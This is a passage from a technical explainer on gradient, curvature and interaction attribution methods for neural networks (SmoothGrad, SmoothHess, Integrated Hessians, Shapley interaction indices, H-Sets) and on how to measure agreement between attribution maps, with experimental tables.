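| Raw gradient | 0.30 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Softplus gradient | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.52 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.49 |
| Softplus gradient and Hessian | 0.0021 | 0.033 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 0.00098 | 0.022 | 0.12 |

At radius 0.25, adding the Hessian to SmoothGrad cut the error from 0.013 to 0.00098, a factor of 13. In units of the logit, the typical error fell from about 0.11 to 0.03. The combination had the lowest error in all 18 settings, including those with two simpler image datasets and those with units inside the networks. On the larger ResNet-101, the Hessian cut the error by a factor of four to five.

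Smoothing the slope had already reduced the error by a factor of 23, a larger improvement than adding the Hessian gave. The errors also vary a lot between images. SmoothGrad's error at radius 0.25 had a standard deviation of 0.047, more than three times the mean, so a few difficult images probably account for much of the mean error.

The other test uses adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image chosen to make the network misclassify it. The first-order attack takes a step of fixed length against the gradient of the predicted class's probability. The second-order attack looks for the point within the same distance where the Taylor expansion, computed with a simplified Hessian, is lowest. The table gives the percentage of 200 CIFAR-10 images that kept their original prediction, so a lower percentage means a stronger attack.

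| Attack based on | Length 0.1 | Length 0.2 | Length 0.4 | Length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 69.0 | 51.5 | 34.0 | 21.5 |
| Raw gradient and unsmoothed Hessian | 68.0 | 51.5 | 32.5 | 22.0 |
| Softplus gradient | 66.5 | 47.5 | 29.5 | 8.5 |
| Softplus gradient and Hessian | 64.5 | 42.0 | 23.5 | 7.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 42.0 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 62.5 | 38.5 | 15.0 | 4.5 |

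Here SmoothHess improved on SmoothGrad by at most 3.5 percentage points, or seven images, and at length 1 it made the attack worse. The unsmoothed Hessian, whose curvature comes entirely from the softmax, added almost nothing to the raw gradient.

Much of the gap between the two tests comes from the direction of the step. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, and a random step in that many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Its first-order effect is typically about 1/55 that of an equally long step along the gradient, so second-order terms can matter more. An attack moves roughly along the gradient, where the first-order term dominates. The output being explained also differs, as it is a logit in one test and a probability in the other.

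So the Hessian contains information that the slopes lack, mainly about how the network behaves in ordinary directions around an image. For finding the most damaging small change, it adds little to a well-smoothed gradient. Neither test isolates the curvature map, because both use the full Hessian, including interactions. A comparison using only the diagonal entries would have shown how much of the 13-fold gain comes from curvature.

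### Choosing β or the noise width

A natural way to choose σ is to start from the size of the neighbourhood that the map should describe. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise lands almost entirely at a distance of about σ√n from the input, where n is the number of features. To cover a radius r, Torop and colleagues therefore started from σ = r/√n, which is about 0.0045 for CIFAR-10 and a radius of 0.25. They tried r/√n, three quarters of it and half of it, and three quarters performed best on the validation images for every dataset and radius.

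One passage in their paper gives r/√n as the variance instead of the standard deviation. In this example, using that variance would put the noise about 15 times too far from the image.

These widths are much smaller than the σ that *SmoothGrad* recommends for clear pictures, which is 10–20% of the pixel range. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that is 0.1 to 0.2, at least 22 times as wide. A map made for visual clarity can therefore describe a very different neighbourhood of the same photograph from one made for local accuracy.

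Softplus has no comparable rule for choosing β. In the prediction-error test, the best β for the logit at radius 0.25 was 400 for a small network trained on handwritten digits, 11.5 for ResNet-18 and 41 for ResNet-101. Doubling the radius roughly halved the best β in the first two networks, but no single value suited all three. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of about 1 worked well for stable gradient maps, and used 10 to 100 when they wanted Softplus to mimic a ReLU network. For DenseNet-121, another convolutional classifier, they needed 30 to 300, because at smaller values the Softplus gradient map did not resemble the original one. Comparing the two maps takes little compute and can be done for any network, but a better check is to run the prediction-error test for several values of β at the chosen radius.

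Multiplying a logit by ten multiplies its slopes and curvatures by ten without making it any less linear. To compare curvature between networks, Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide the size of the Hessian by the size of the gradient. This division does not change the ranking of pixels within a map.

### Computing costs

Software can multiply the Hessian by a vector v without building the Hessian, by computing the gradient, taking its dot product with v and differentiating again. This Hessian-vector product takes a small multiple of the computation needed for an ordinary gradient. If v is 1 for feature i and 0 elsewhere, the result is column i of the Hessian, which contains the curvature of feature i and all its interactions. Mehrotra and colleagues use this method to examine one seed pixel at a time, which saves computation.

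The full table takes n such products and has n² entries, which is about 9 million for a CIFAR-10 image and about 23 billion for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Najafi and colleagues give the complexity as order n for the diagonal alone and n² for the full table. This is true of storage. But with standard automatic differentiation, each exact diagonal entry needs its own Hessian-vector product, and the same n products would fill the full table, so keeping only the diagonal mostly saves memory.

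Estimating the Laplacian takes less computation than calculating it exactly. Hutchinson's method uses vectors v whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. The product of vᵢ and the i-th entry of Hv equals Hᵢᵢ on average, so the sum of these products estimates the Laplacian. *TASTE* used five such vectors on images of handwritten digits, but describes a reasonable estimate as computationally infeasible on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. If the method is used to make a curvature map, the error in each diagonal entry comes from that feature's interactions, so with few vectors the map can resemble an interaction map.

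Computing the diagonal of SmoothHess takes only m gradients and one multiplication per feature for each gradient, which is practical even for large photographs. The same gradients also give SmoothGrad with almost no extra computation. The full SmoothHess table adds n² multiplications per sample, and the number of samples needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to n.

### FFCA's Non-linearity score

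FFCA turns curvature into one number per feature by averaging over a dataset:

Non-linearityᵢ = the mean of |∂²f/∂xᵢ²| over the inputs

Najafi and colleagues compute Non-linearity after replacing ReLU with Softplus. In the function f = 3a + 2b² + 4cd, Non-linearity separates b from c and d, which Volatility cannot do. Because Non-linearity uses an absolute value, it cannot distinguish a U-shaped effect from one with diminishing returns.

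Averaging over the data makes the score less dependent on β than a single map is, at least for one unit. The bump always has an area of 1, so if the data are spread evenly around the kink, a narrow tall bump and a wide low one give the same average. With many units, the average still depends on β to some extent, because wide bumps of opposite sign overlap and partly cancel before the absolute value is taken, while narrow ones stay apart and add up.

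Data preparation also affects the measured curvature. FFCA converts each feature to ranks between 0 and 1 before measuring derivatives. Ranking stretches some parts of a feature's range and compresses others, so an effect that is linear in dollars may be curved in ranks. Anyone reproducing the score should check which scale the derivatives refer to.

In one of FFCA's loan experiments, Najafi and colleagues used the Non-linearity score to help improve a linear model that explained about 1% of the variance in the target. The debt-to-income ratio had a Non-linearity of 6.9 and an Impact of only 3.4, while the other features scored below 0.7 on Non-linearity. They added the square of the ratio and the product of two features with high interaction scores, and the explained variance rose to 70%. Because they added both terms at once, the squared term's contribution is unknown.

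## Measuring pairwise interactions and turning them into a map

Curvature gives one number per feature, but n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, about 4.7 million for a CIFAR-10 image. Making an interaction map therefore requires choosing how to score each pair and how to combine millions of pair scores into one score per pixel. Either choice can introduce first-order information into a map meant to show interactions.

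### From the input Hessian to Integrated Hessians

The simplest score for features i and j is the off-diagonal Hessian entry Hᵢⱼ. It requires no baseline but describes only the neighbourhood of the input. If the network has ReLU units, the size of that neighbourhood depends on the smoothing. Like the gradient, Hᵢⱼ is a rate of change, so it does not measure how much the pair adds to the current output.

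Integrated Hessians measures that contribution. A feature's Integrated Gradients score IGᵢ is itself a function of the input, so Janizek and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to it again to measure how much feature j contributed to the score of feature i. The derivation for two different features has three steps.

1. Differentiate IGᵢ with respect to xⱼ. Inside the integral, xⱼ appears multiplied by α, so the chain rule gives ∂IGᵢ/∂xⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ α Hᵢⱼ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.
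2. Evaluate this derivative at the point x′ + β(x − x′) on the line from the baseline to the input. Every distance from the baseline shrinks by the factor β, which gives β(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ α Hᵢⱼ(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα.
3. Average over β and multiply by xⱼ − x′ⱼ, as Integrated Gradients requires.

The result is

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ Hᵢⱼ(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

The self term Γᵢᵢ has the same form, plus a first-order term, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the average of gᵢ(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) over α and β. The first-order term comes from the product rule, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ also depends on xᵢ.

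Substituting u = αβ turns the double integral into a single one, in which the Hessian at a fraction u of the way to the input has weight −u ln u. This weight peaks at u ≈ 0.37 and is zero at the input itself (u = 1), so Integrated Hessians and the Hessian at the input can disagree completely without either being wrong.

In practice, a computer replaces the integrals with a sum over sampled points. Janizek and colleagues found that fewer than 300 points were enough for the scores to add up approximately as they should, and about 50 often sufficed. For a one-layer Softplus network, their upper bound on the number of points grows with β², where β is the sharpness of the Softplus curve, so heavier smoothing (a smaller β) also saves computation.

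### Why a contribution already contains interactions

Applying the completeness property of Integrated Gradients to the function IGᵢ gives

Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ(x) = IGᵢ(x) − IGᵢ(x′)

The last term is zero, because at the baseline the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Separating the self term from the rest of the row leaves

IGᵢ(x) = Γᵢᵢ(x) + Σ_{j≠i} Γᵢⱼ(x)

A feature's Integrated Gradients score is therefore its self term plus all its interactions, so summing each row of an Integrated Hessians table, with signs kept, only reproduces the Integrated Gradients map. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, checked this identity numerically on a regression model with eight inputs. Computing the first-order scores directly gave approximately the same values as summing either of two versions of the second-order table.

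In one application, Janizek and colleagues modelled how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs, using 12,362 combinations of a drug pair and a patient's cells. The presence of Venetoclax was the most important feature, but its contribution varied a lot between samples. Some of that variation came from the other drug in the pair, because the model had learned a strong negative interaction between Venetoclax and Artemisinin, which external data confirmed. First-order scores alone would have shown the variation but not this reason for it.

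Other first-order methods also absorb interactions, in different proportions. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, write the scores of all fourteen methods as weighted sums of independent effects and interaction effects. Their example is a scene classifier whose "study room" output is

f = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book

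where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if not. With all three present, the Shapley value gives the book its own 3 and a third of the interaction, 3.67 in total, and so does Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. Occlusion gives it the whole interaction, 5 in total.

The self term can also include interactions between features. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, all four entries of the Integrated Hessians table are 1/4, so each feature has a nonzero self term even though neither changes the output while the other is zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, regard this as a flaw and propose an augmented version that assigns a pure pair interaction entirely to the pair. However, the rows of the augmented table may no longer add up to Integrated Gradients. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives the features 2/3 and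 1/3, while the augmented table contains a single pair score of 1, which gives each feature 1/2 when split equally.

### XOR

The network with two on/off inputs mentioned at the start, whose output is high when exactly one of them is on, computes the function XOR ("exclusive or"). Janizek and colleagues explain its output at (0, 0) and (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline. The output is low at both points, and Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of 0 at each. At (1, 1), Integrated Hessians gives each feature a self term of 5.48 and the pair an interaction of −5.48. Either feature alone would raise the output, but together their effects cancel. Each row sums to 0, which is that feature's Integrated Gradients score. At (0, 0), every Integrated Hessians entry is 0.

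The polynomial f = a + b − 2ab has the same on/off behaviour and is easy to work by hand:

| Measure | Polynomial at (0, 0) | Polynomial at (1, 1) | Network at (0, 0) | Network at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, each feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input Hessian, off-diagonal | −2 | −2 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Integrated Hessians, off-diagonal | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −5.48 |

The local Hessian detects the interaction in the polynomial but not in the trained network. The failure therefore comes from the network's flatness around its four possible inputs, rather than from XOR itself.

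The zero for (0, 0) may also be misleading, because Integrated Hessians gives zero whenever the input equals the baseline, whatever the network computes. With (1, 1) as the baseline, the polynomial's scores swap, and the interaction appears at (0, 0). More generally, Γᵢⱼ can be non-zero only if both features differ from their baseline values, so with a black baseline, a black pixel's interaction score with every other pixel is zero.

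### The Shapley interaction index

The Shapley interaction index, from cooperative game theory, uses no derivatives. Let v(S) be the network's output when the features in the set S have their actual values and all the others have their baseline values. For a pair i, j and a set S of other features, called the context, the index starts from the difference

Δ(i, j, S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

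This is how much more feature i adds to the output when j is present than when it is absent. The index is the average over all contexts, with equal weight on every context size:

I(i, j) = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] Δ(i, j, S)

With two features, the only context is the empty set. For XOR at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 0 with both features on, 1 with just one on and 0 with neither, so the index is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. The calculation uses only the four corners, so the flat regions around them don't affect the result.

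For a smooth function of two features, the index equals the integral of H₁₂ over the whole rectangle between the baseline and the input. Integrated Hessians uses the same second derivative along the rectangle's diagonal, and the input Hessian uses it at one corner. This makes the differences between the measures easier to remember:

| | Input Hessian | Integrated Hessians | Shapley interaction index |
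|---|---|---|---|
| Where it examines the network | At the input | On the line from baseline to input | At every on/off combination of features |
| Baseline | None | Required | Required |
| ReLU units | Need smoothing | Need smoothing | No change needed |
| Computation for all pairs | One Hessian | Up to 300 Hessians | Grows exponentially with the number of features |
| Scores add up to the change in output | No | Yes | No |
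| Score for x₁x₂ at (1, 1), zero baseline | 1 | 1/4, entered twice | 1 |

All three measures are linear, so the scores of a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores. They also give identical scores to any two networks that compute the same function, and they treat interchangeable features alike. But the input Hessian's entries are not guaranteed to relate to the change in output. In Integrated Hessians, by contrast, if only two features differ from the baseline and the output changes, their self terms and interactions must add up to exactly that change.

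The Shapley interaction index lacks this additivity because it satisfies other axioms instead, which define interactions of larger groups recursively from those of smaller ones. A variant called the Shapley–Taylor index has it. Janizek and colleagues call the choice between these properties subjective. That seems right, since a user who only wants to rank pairs doesn't need the scores to add up.

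Computation time is the more practical constraint. In a timing comparison on 1,000 samples with 500 features each, computing a Shapley index would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours, even when approximated with 200 random samples.

When there is no natural choice of baseline, a user can average Integrated Hessians over many baselines drawn from the training data. Averaging worked better than any single baseline that Janizek and colleagues tried in one of their synthetic tests.

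### Testing Integrated Hessians by removing interactions

Comparing interaction methods requires data in which the true interactions are known. Janizek and colleagues adapted a benchmark called Remove and Retrain, which removes the features that a method ranks highest, retrains the network and measures how much its performance drops. Interactions are harder to remove than individual features. In the function x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₃x₄, the only interaction is between x₃ and x₄, but removing x₁ and x₂ reduces performance far more because of their separate effects.

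They therefore removed interactions from the labels. Each label was a weighted sum of 20 terms, each combining one of the 45 possible pairs of ten normally distributed features. A three-layer ReLU network learned the task almost perfectly. For each sample, the researchers multiplied the terms for a method's highest-ranked pairs by random noise. They retrained the network five times at each stage. With a better ranking, the noise corrupts the larger terms first, so the error rises faster.

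They repeated the test with five kinds of term: the product, maximum and minimum of the two features, and the hyperbolic tangent and cosine of their sum. Integrated Hessians beat the input Hessian and three other heuristic methods on all five, and performed about as well as the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley–Taylor index. An earlier version of the paper, from 2020, claimed that Integrated Hessians outperformed every existing method, so the later result is the one to cite.

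The input Hessian's poor result should be interpreted with care, because the test measures contributions, which puts a measure of local sensitivity at a disadvantage even if it is perfectly accurate. For a term c·xᵢxⱼ, the Hessian entry is c in every sample, but the term's size depends on the values of xᵢ and xⱼ. Integrated Hessians with a zero baseline gives c·xᵢxⱼ/4, which ranks the product terms exactly by size. The test is also much simpler than one on photographs, since it has ten independent features and no interactions beyond pairs.

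### Reducing the pairs to one score per feature

FFCA's Interaction score adds up one row of the Hessian, without signs, and averages over a dataset:

Interactionᵢ = Σ_{j≠i} (the mean of |Hᵢⱼ| over the inputs)

In the loan experiment where credit history depended on recent inquiries, Najafi and colleagues report Interaction scores of 2.45 and 2.52 for these two features and at most 0.34 for the others. In the network trained without the inquiries, the score for credit history fell to 0.18. So the score responds to a real interaction, at least when a feature interacts with only one other feature.

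When a feature interacts with several others, its score does not show which ones. The network that guided the improved linear model gave loan purpose a score of 6.90, recent inquiries 5.34, employment stability 2.04 and the debt-to-income ratio 0.32. These four features form six pairs, and four row sums cannot determine six values. Employment stability might interact with loan purpose, with inquiries or with both. In several experiments, Najafi and colleagues also draw the full table as a heatmap, which shows the individual interactions among a few loan variables but is impractical for pixels.

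The sum also does not show how many partners a feature has. One interaction of 4 and 40 interactions of 0.1 both give 4. On images, this favours pixels with many weak partners over pixels with a few strong ones. Small errors in the entries also add up, because absolute values cannot cancel. If each of a CIFAR-10 pixel channel's 3,071 true interactions were zero but the estimates had a standard error of 0.01, the expected score would be about 25.

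Losing the signs matters because they can explain a prediction. Janizek and colleagues found that, in the phrase "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", a sentiment model had negative interactions between "movie" and each adjective, but positive interactions among the adjectives. Once one adjective has made the review negative, each further adjective adds less. Absolute values merge these opposite patterns into one large score.

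A common shortcut for images is to measure interactions between blocks of pixels. Dividing a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into blocks of 16 by 16 gives 196 features and 19,110 pairs, which is manageable. Najafi and colleagues call the interaction estimate in their bird experiment "intentionally coarse (blockwise)" and say that it emphasises the same large-scale structures as their other maps.

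If a block's pixels all move together, grouping also changes what counts as an interaction. Suppose f = ab and both pixels lie in the same block. Raising both by t gives (a + t)(b + t), whose second derivative with respect to t is 2. The interaction of 1 between two pixels that have no curvature of their own becomes curvature within the block. Interactions between blocks can also vanish, because positive and negative entries cancel in the sum. A blockwise interaction map should therefore be shown beside a curvature map made with the same blocks, not single pixels.

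### H-Sets starts from the first-order map

H-Sets, by Mehrotra and colleagues, builds sets of interacting pixels instead of computing one number per row, so it keeps some of the grouping that a row sum loses.

1. Divide the photograph into regions with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose image segmenter.
2. In a region, choose the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score as the seed.
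3. Compute the seed's row of the Hessian and keep the pixels whose entries exceed a threshold, 0.5 by default.
4. Add these pixels to the set, preferring those in the same region, up to a limit of 2,000 features on ImageNet and 3,000 on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs.
5. If there is room left, continue from the pixel that interacts most strongly with the seed. Then move to another region, until there are five sets.

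The threshold applies to the signed entry, so a pair with a strongly negative interaction, like the one in XOR, does not qualify.

H-Sets uses the Hessian to group pixels into sets, then scores each set using only first derivatives. It averages the absolute slope in the direction of the set's pixels along the line from a baseline to the input, and combines this average with the scores of random subsets. The resulting score determines how brightly the pixels appear in the map. For f = a + b, which has no interaction, the set {a, b} would still get a positive score.

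Mehrotra and colleagues tested how much the seed matters by replacing it with a random pixel. They measured faithfulness with ROAD, a metric that replaces the highest-ranked pixels with noisy estimates from their surroundings and records how far the classifier's accuracy drops. Higher scores are better. The table combines this ablation with their separate comparison of segmentation methods.

| Dataset and network | Top pixel, SAM | Random pixel, SAM | Top pixel, no regions | Random pixel, no regions |
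|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV3 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| CUB, VGG16 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| CUB, ResNet101 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| CUB, DenseNet121 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| CUB, MobileNetV3 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

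Seeds from Integrated Gradients scored higher than random seeds in every comparison. With SAM regions, they raised the average score by 0.065 on ImageNet and by 0.11 on the bird images. With random seeds, SAM made no difference on average. On the bird images, a plain Integrated Gradients map scored between 0.56 and 0.61, which was better than H-Sets with random seeds on three of the four networks. On ImageNet, H-Sets with random seeds still clearly beat Integrated Gradients on VGG16 and MobileNetV3, so the Hessian search can still help when the seeds are random.

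Other settings mattered less. On MobileNetV3 with ImageNet, the ROAD score stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 as the threshold varied from 0.1 to 0.8. This may be because H-Sets adds the strongest partners first and usually reaches the size limit before the threshold has any effect.

Starting from the top pixel is sensible if the goal is a faithful picture. But because the search begins in the places that Integrated Gradients highlights, an H-Sets map will tend to highlight them too. The overlap between the two maps comes partly from this design choice, so it isn't independent evidence that sensitivity and interaction coincide.

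### Interactions among three or more features

The study-room classifier contains an interaction that no pair explains, since its second term requires the desk, the lamp and the book. Pairwise measures have to divide such a term among the pairs. The Shapley–Taylor index for pairs gives each of the three pairs 2/3. It would give exactly the same scores to another classifier,

g = 3·book + ⅔(book·desk + book·lamp + desk·lamp)

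With all three objects present, both outputs are 5. Removing the lamp lowers f to 3 but g only to 3.67. So two networks can have identical tables of pairwise interactions and still respond differently to the same edit.

*Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning* (Lerman, Venuto and colleagues, 2020) defines an interaction among ℓ features as the derivative of the output with respect to all ℓ of them. For the study room, the third derivative is 2 everywhere. Searching for interactions is difficult because there are so many combinations, including about 4.8 billion triples in a CIFAR-10 image. A group of features can interact only if all its smaller subgroups do, so the paper's search method extends only the strongest groups found so far. H-Sets uses the same argument to grow its sets from pairs.

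The argument holds for the function as a whole but can fail at a single input. For f = xyz at (0, 0, 0), all the pairwise derivatives are zero, while the third derivative is 1. A search that starts from pairs at that point would find no pairs to extend. Lerman and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging over a few representative samples. H-Sets works on one image at a time, so it lacks that protection.

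Butler and colleagues extend Integrated Hessians by applying Integrated Gradients three times. They generated 500 samples from a formula with eight features,

3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈

plus noise, and fitted a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical model. The third-order scores recovered the expected groups. Summing them over one feature gives back the second-order scores, by the same reasoning as the identity above. But repeated Integrated Gradients also sends much of an interaction to smaller groups. By the rule that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give, only 2/9 of a product x₁x₂x₃ goes to the three features as a group, 2/3 goes to pairs and 1/9 to single features. A small third-order score can therefore come from a large three-way interaction.

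There is a cheaper way to detect that pairs are not the whole story. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, split the Shapley interaction index by the size m of the context:

I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) = the mean of Δ(i, j, S) over all contexts S with m features

The number m is called the order of the interaction, although the interaction is still between one pair of features. For images, the features are patches, and the contexts range from an almost entirely masked picture to an almost complete one.

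Deng and colleagues found that interactions were strong when fewer than about 10% or more than about 90% of the other features were present, and much weaker around the middle. If a network had only pairwise interactions, Δ(i, j, S) would be the same in every context, and the strength of I⁽ᵐ⁾ would not vary with m. The U-shaped pattern appeared in convolutional networks, transformers for images and text, models of 3D shapes and small networks for tabular data, and it was present by the tenth epoch of training.

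Their explanation is that medium-sized contexts are the most numerous and varied, so training receives inconsistent signals about them. A derivation based on this idea reproduces the U-shape, but they had to replace the real number of features with a much smaller effective number, which makes the fit less impressive than it looks. The measurement may also cause some of the dip, because they average over contexts before taking absolute values. This lets positive and negative interactions cancel, especially at medium sizes, where there are far more contexts to average over.

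Cancellation would still require the pair's interaction to change with its context, which is impossible in a network with only pairwise interactions. The U-shape is therefore good evidence that groups of three or more features interact in all these kinds of network. An off-diagonal Hessian entry at an unmasked photograph measures a pair's interaction with every other feature present, and it can be quite different once part of the photograph is covered.

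## Measuring how closely the maps agree

A correlation of 0.6 between a sensitivity map and a curvature map can be high or low, depending on the settings used to compute each map, the choice of correlation coefficient, and the values that coefficient takes for maps that should match and for maps that should not.

### Matching the maps first

Sarpong and Commey give a short protocol for when two attribution methods disagree about a prediction. Researchers check that both methods explain the same output with the same features, and compare their baselines and how they represent an absent feature. They also estimate each method's approximation error by running it again with more samples or steps. They should report a substantive disagreement only if all of this matches.

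Sensitivity, curvature and interaction are different quantities by design, so they need a slightly different list:

1. Explain the same output for the same class. A smoothed copy of a network may predict a different class from the original, so fix the class in advance.
2. Use the same resolution, combine colour channels and blocks by the same rule, and take absolute values at the same stage.
3. Smooth both maps in the same way, with one noise width for SmoothGrad and SmoothHess or one Softplus copy for slopes and curvatures.
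4. Use the same images. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, found that methods agreed less on texts that a model had learned easily than on ambiguous ones, so averages over different sets of inputs are not comparable.

The coefficient should be computed from the raw scores rather than from a saved picture, which has usually been clipped, rescaled and coloured. In their reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask authors to state each of these steps.

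### Choosing a coefficient

Take two maps of a strip of eight pixels:

A = (9, 1, 8, 2, 1, 0, 2, 0)

B = (1, 9, 2, 8, 0, 1, 0, 2)

For each pixel, Pearson's correlation multiplies the difference between its value in A and the mean of A by the difference between its value in B and the mean of B. It then adds up the products and rescales the total to lie between −1 and 1. Here it is −0.18. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same calculation to the pixels' ranks and gives −0.05. Multiplying a map by a positive constant changes neither coefficient, so both can compare measures with different units.

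Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features in one map that are also among the k highest in the other. For A and B, it is 0 at k = 2 and 0.5 at k = 4. Two random sets of k features out of n have an average overlap of k/n, so with eight pixels, the overlap at k = 4 is no higher than expected by chance.

Sign agreement is the share of features that have the same sign in both maps. It is useful for comparing two estimates of the same measure, such as curvature estimated with Softplus and with noise averaging. It means little when comparing sensitivity with curvature, because a positive slope with negative curvature describes an effect that is rising but levelling off.

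Rank correlation gives every feature equal weight, which is a problem for photographs, where most pixels hardly matter. Suppose two maps rank the same 5% of pixels highest, but order the pixels randomly within that group and within the rest. The top-5% overlap is perfect, but Spearman's correlation is only 0.14.

Jukić and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One method gives the first six words scores from 0.01 to 0.06 and "great" a score of 1.00. Another gives those six words the same scores in reverse order and "great" a score of 0.80. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.99, but Kendall's rank correlation, the share of word pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, is −0.43.

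They recommend Pearson, which gave the higher value for nearly every pair of methods they compared on real classifiers, but a higher value doesn't make it the better coefficient. The 0.99 depends entirely on the word "great", without which Pearson's correlation would be −1. Gradient maps often have a few pixels with extreme slopes, and Pearson may measure little besides agreement on those pixels.

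It is safer to report both Spearman's correlation for the whole map and the top-k overlap at several values of k, each with its chance level. Showing the distribution over images also helps, because many images can have negative correlations even when the average is 0.3.

To summarise a whole dataset, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks the regions within each image before averaging, so that images with large raw scores do not dominate. It then applies Pearson correlation to the averaged ranks, because ranking them again would treat a near tie between two regions like a clear gap.

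### What counts as high agreement

The upper reference is how well a measure agrees with itself. For a map that uses random noise, compute it twice with fresh noise and correlate the results. If the errors are independent, a standard statistical formula relates the observed correlation between two measures to the true one:

r_observed ≈ r_true × √(r_s × r_c)

where r_s and r_c are the self-agreement of the sensitivity map and of the curvature map. With values of 0.95 and 0.60, two measures that truly matched would still correlate at only about 0.75.

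This check needs signed scores, because a SmoothHess map computed from too few samples can resemble the sensitivity map. If the true curvature were zero everywhere, the scores would be only sampling error, which is larger where the slopes are steep. The absolute scores from two runs would therefore correlate, even though the signed scores would not.

Raw gradients and Softplus maps contain no randomness, so recomputing them gives the same map. Their consistency can instead be tested by varying a setting whose exact value is arbitrary, such as β. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) ran a similar test in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, using a method that alters patches of a radar image and records the effect on a flood detector. They varied the size and shape of the patches and tried five ways of filling them. Some of the resulting maps contradicted one another, although the method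 and the network were the same. If a measure's own maps agree this poorly across reasonable settings, its low agreement with another measure is unsurprising.

Retraining the network with a new random seed is no substitute, because it changes the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) treats stability across equivalent models as a separate question.

The lower reference comes from maps that should not match. One version, which needs no new computation, correlates each photograph's sensitivity map with the curvature map of a different photograph. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so maps of unrelated photographs can agree quite well.

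The other version gives the network random weights and recomputes both maps for the same photograph. Sarpong and Commey describe randomisation as a check on a single method. If the map barely changes when the weights are randomised, it can't be explaining what the network learned. They call passing this check necessary but not sufficient. Guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradient as it passes through ReLU units, fails it. Correlating sensitivity with curvature in the randomised network compares the two measures instead. Any agreement comes from the photograph, the architecture or the processing, since the network has learned nothing.

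Suppose the two maps correlate at 0.60 in the trained network, at 0.45 for mismatched photographs and at 0.55 in the randomised network. The 0.60 would then be weak evidence about what the network had learned.

### The 2022 study of practitioners and methods

Krishna and colleagues derived their coefficients from interviews with the 25 data scientists. Twenty-one relied most on which features ranked highest, 19 looked at the signs, 18 at the order of the top features, and 16 at the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. Twenty-four thought the raw scores of different methods were not directly comparable.

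Six coefficients are based on these answers. COMPAS, one of the four datasets, describes criminal defendants by seven features, and the top-k coefficients for it used k = 5. The table also gives the average value of each coefficient for two unrelated rankings in that setting, assuming positive and negative signs are equally likely.

| Coefficient | What it measures | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top five found in both maps | 0.71 |
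| Sign agreement | The same, with matching signs | 0.36 |
| Rank agreement | The same, with matching ranks | 0.14 |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, with matching signs and ranks | 0.07 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs in the same order | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over all seven | 0 |

Any two sets of five features chosen from the same seven must share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6. Krishna and colleagues found slightly higher values for feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than for the other coefficients, but chance alone would produce the same pattern.

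Their comparison of specific methods is more informative. For every model and coefficient they tried on COMPAS, the two methods that measure sensitivity, the raw gradient and SmoothGrad, agreed strongly with each other. So did the two that measure contribution, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Each sensitivity method disagreed strongly with both contribution methods.

For news texts, one study compared each method's top 11 words, a number equal to a quarter of the average text length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The raw gradient and gradient times input had a feature agreement of 0.61, well above the chance level of about 0.25.

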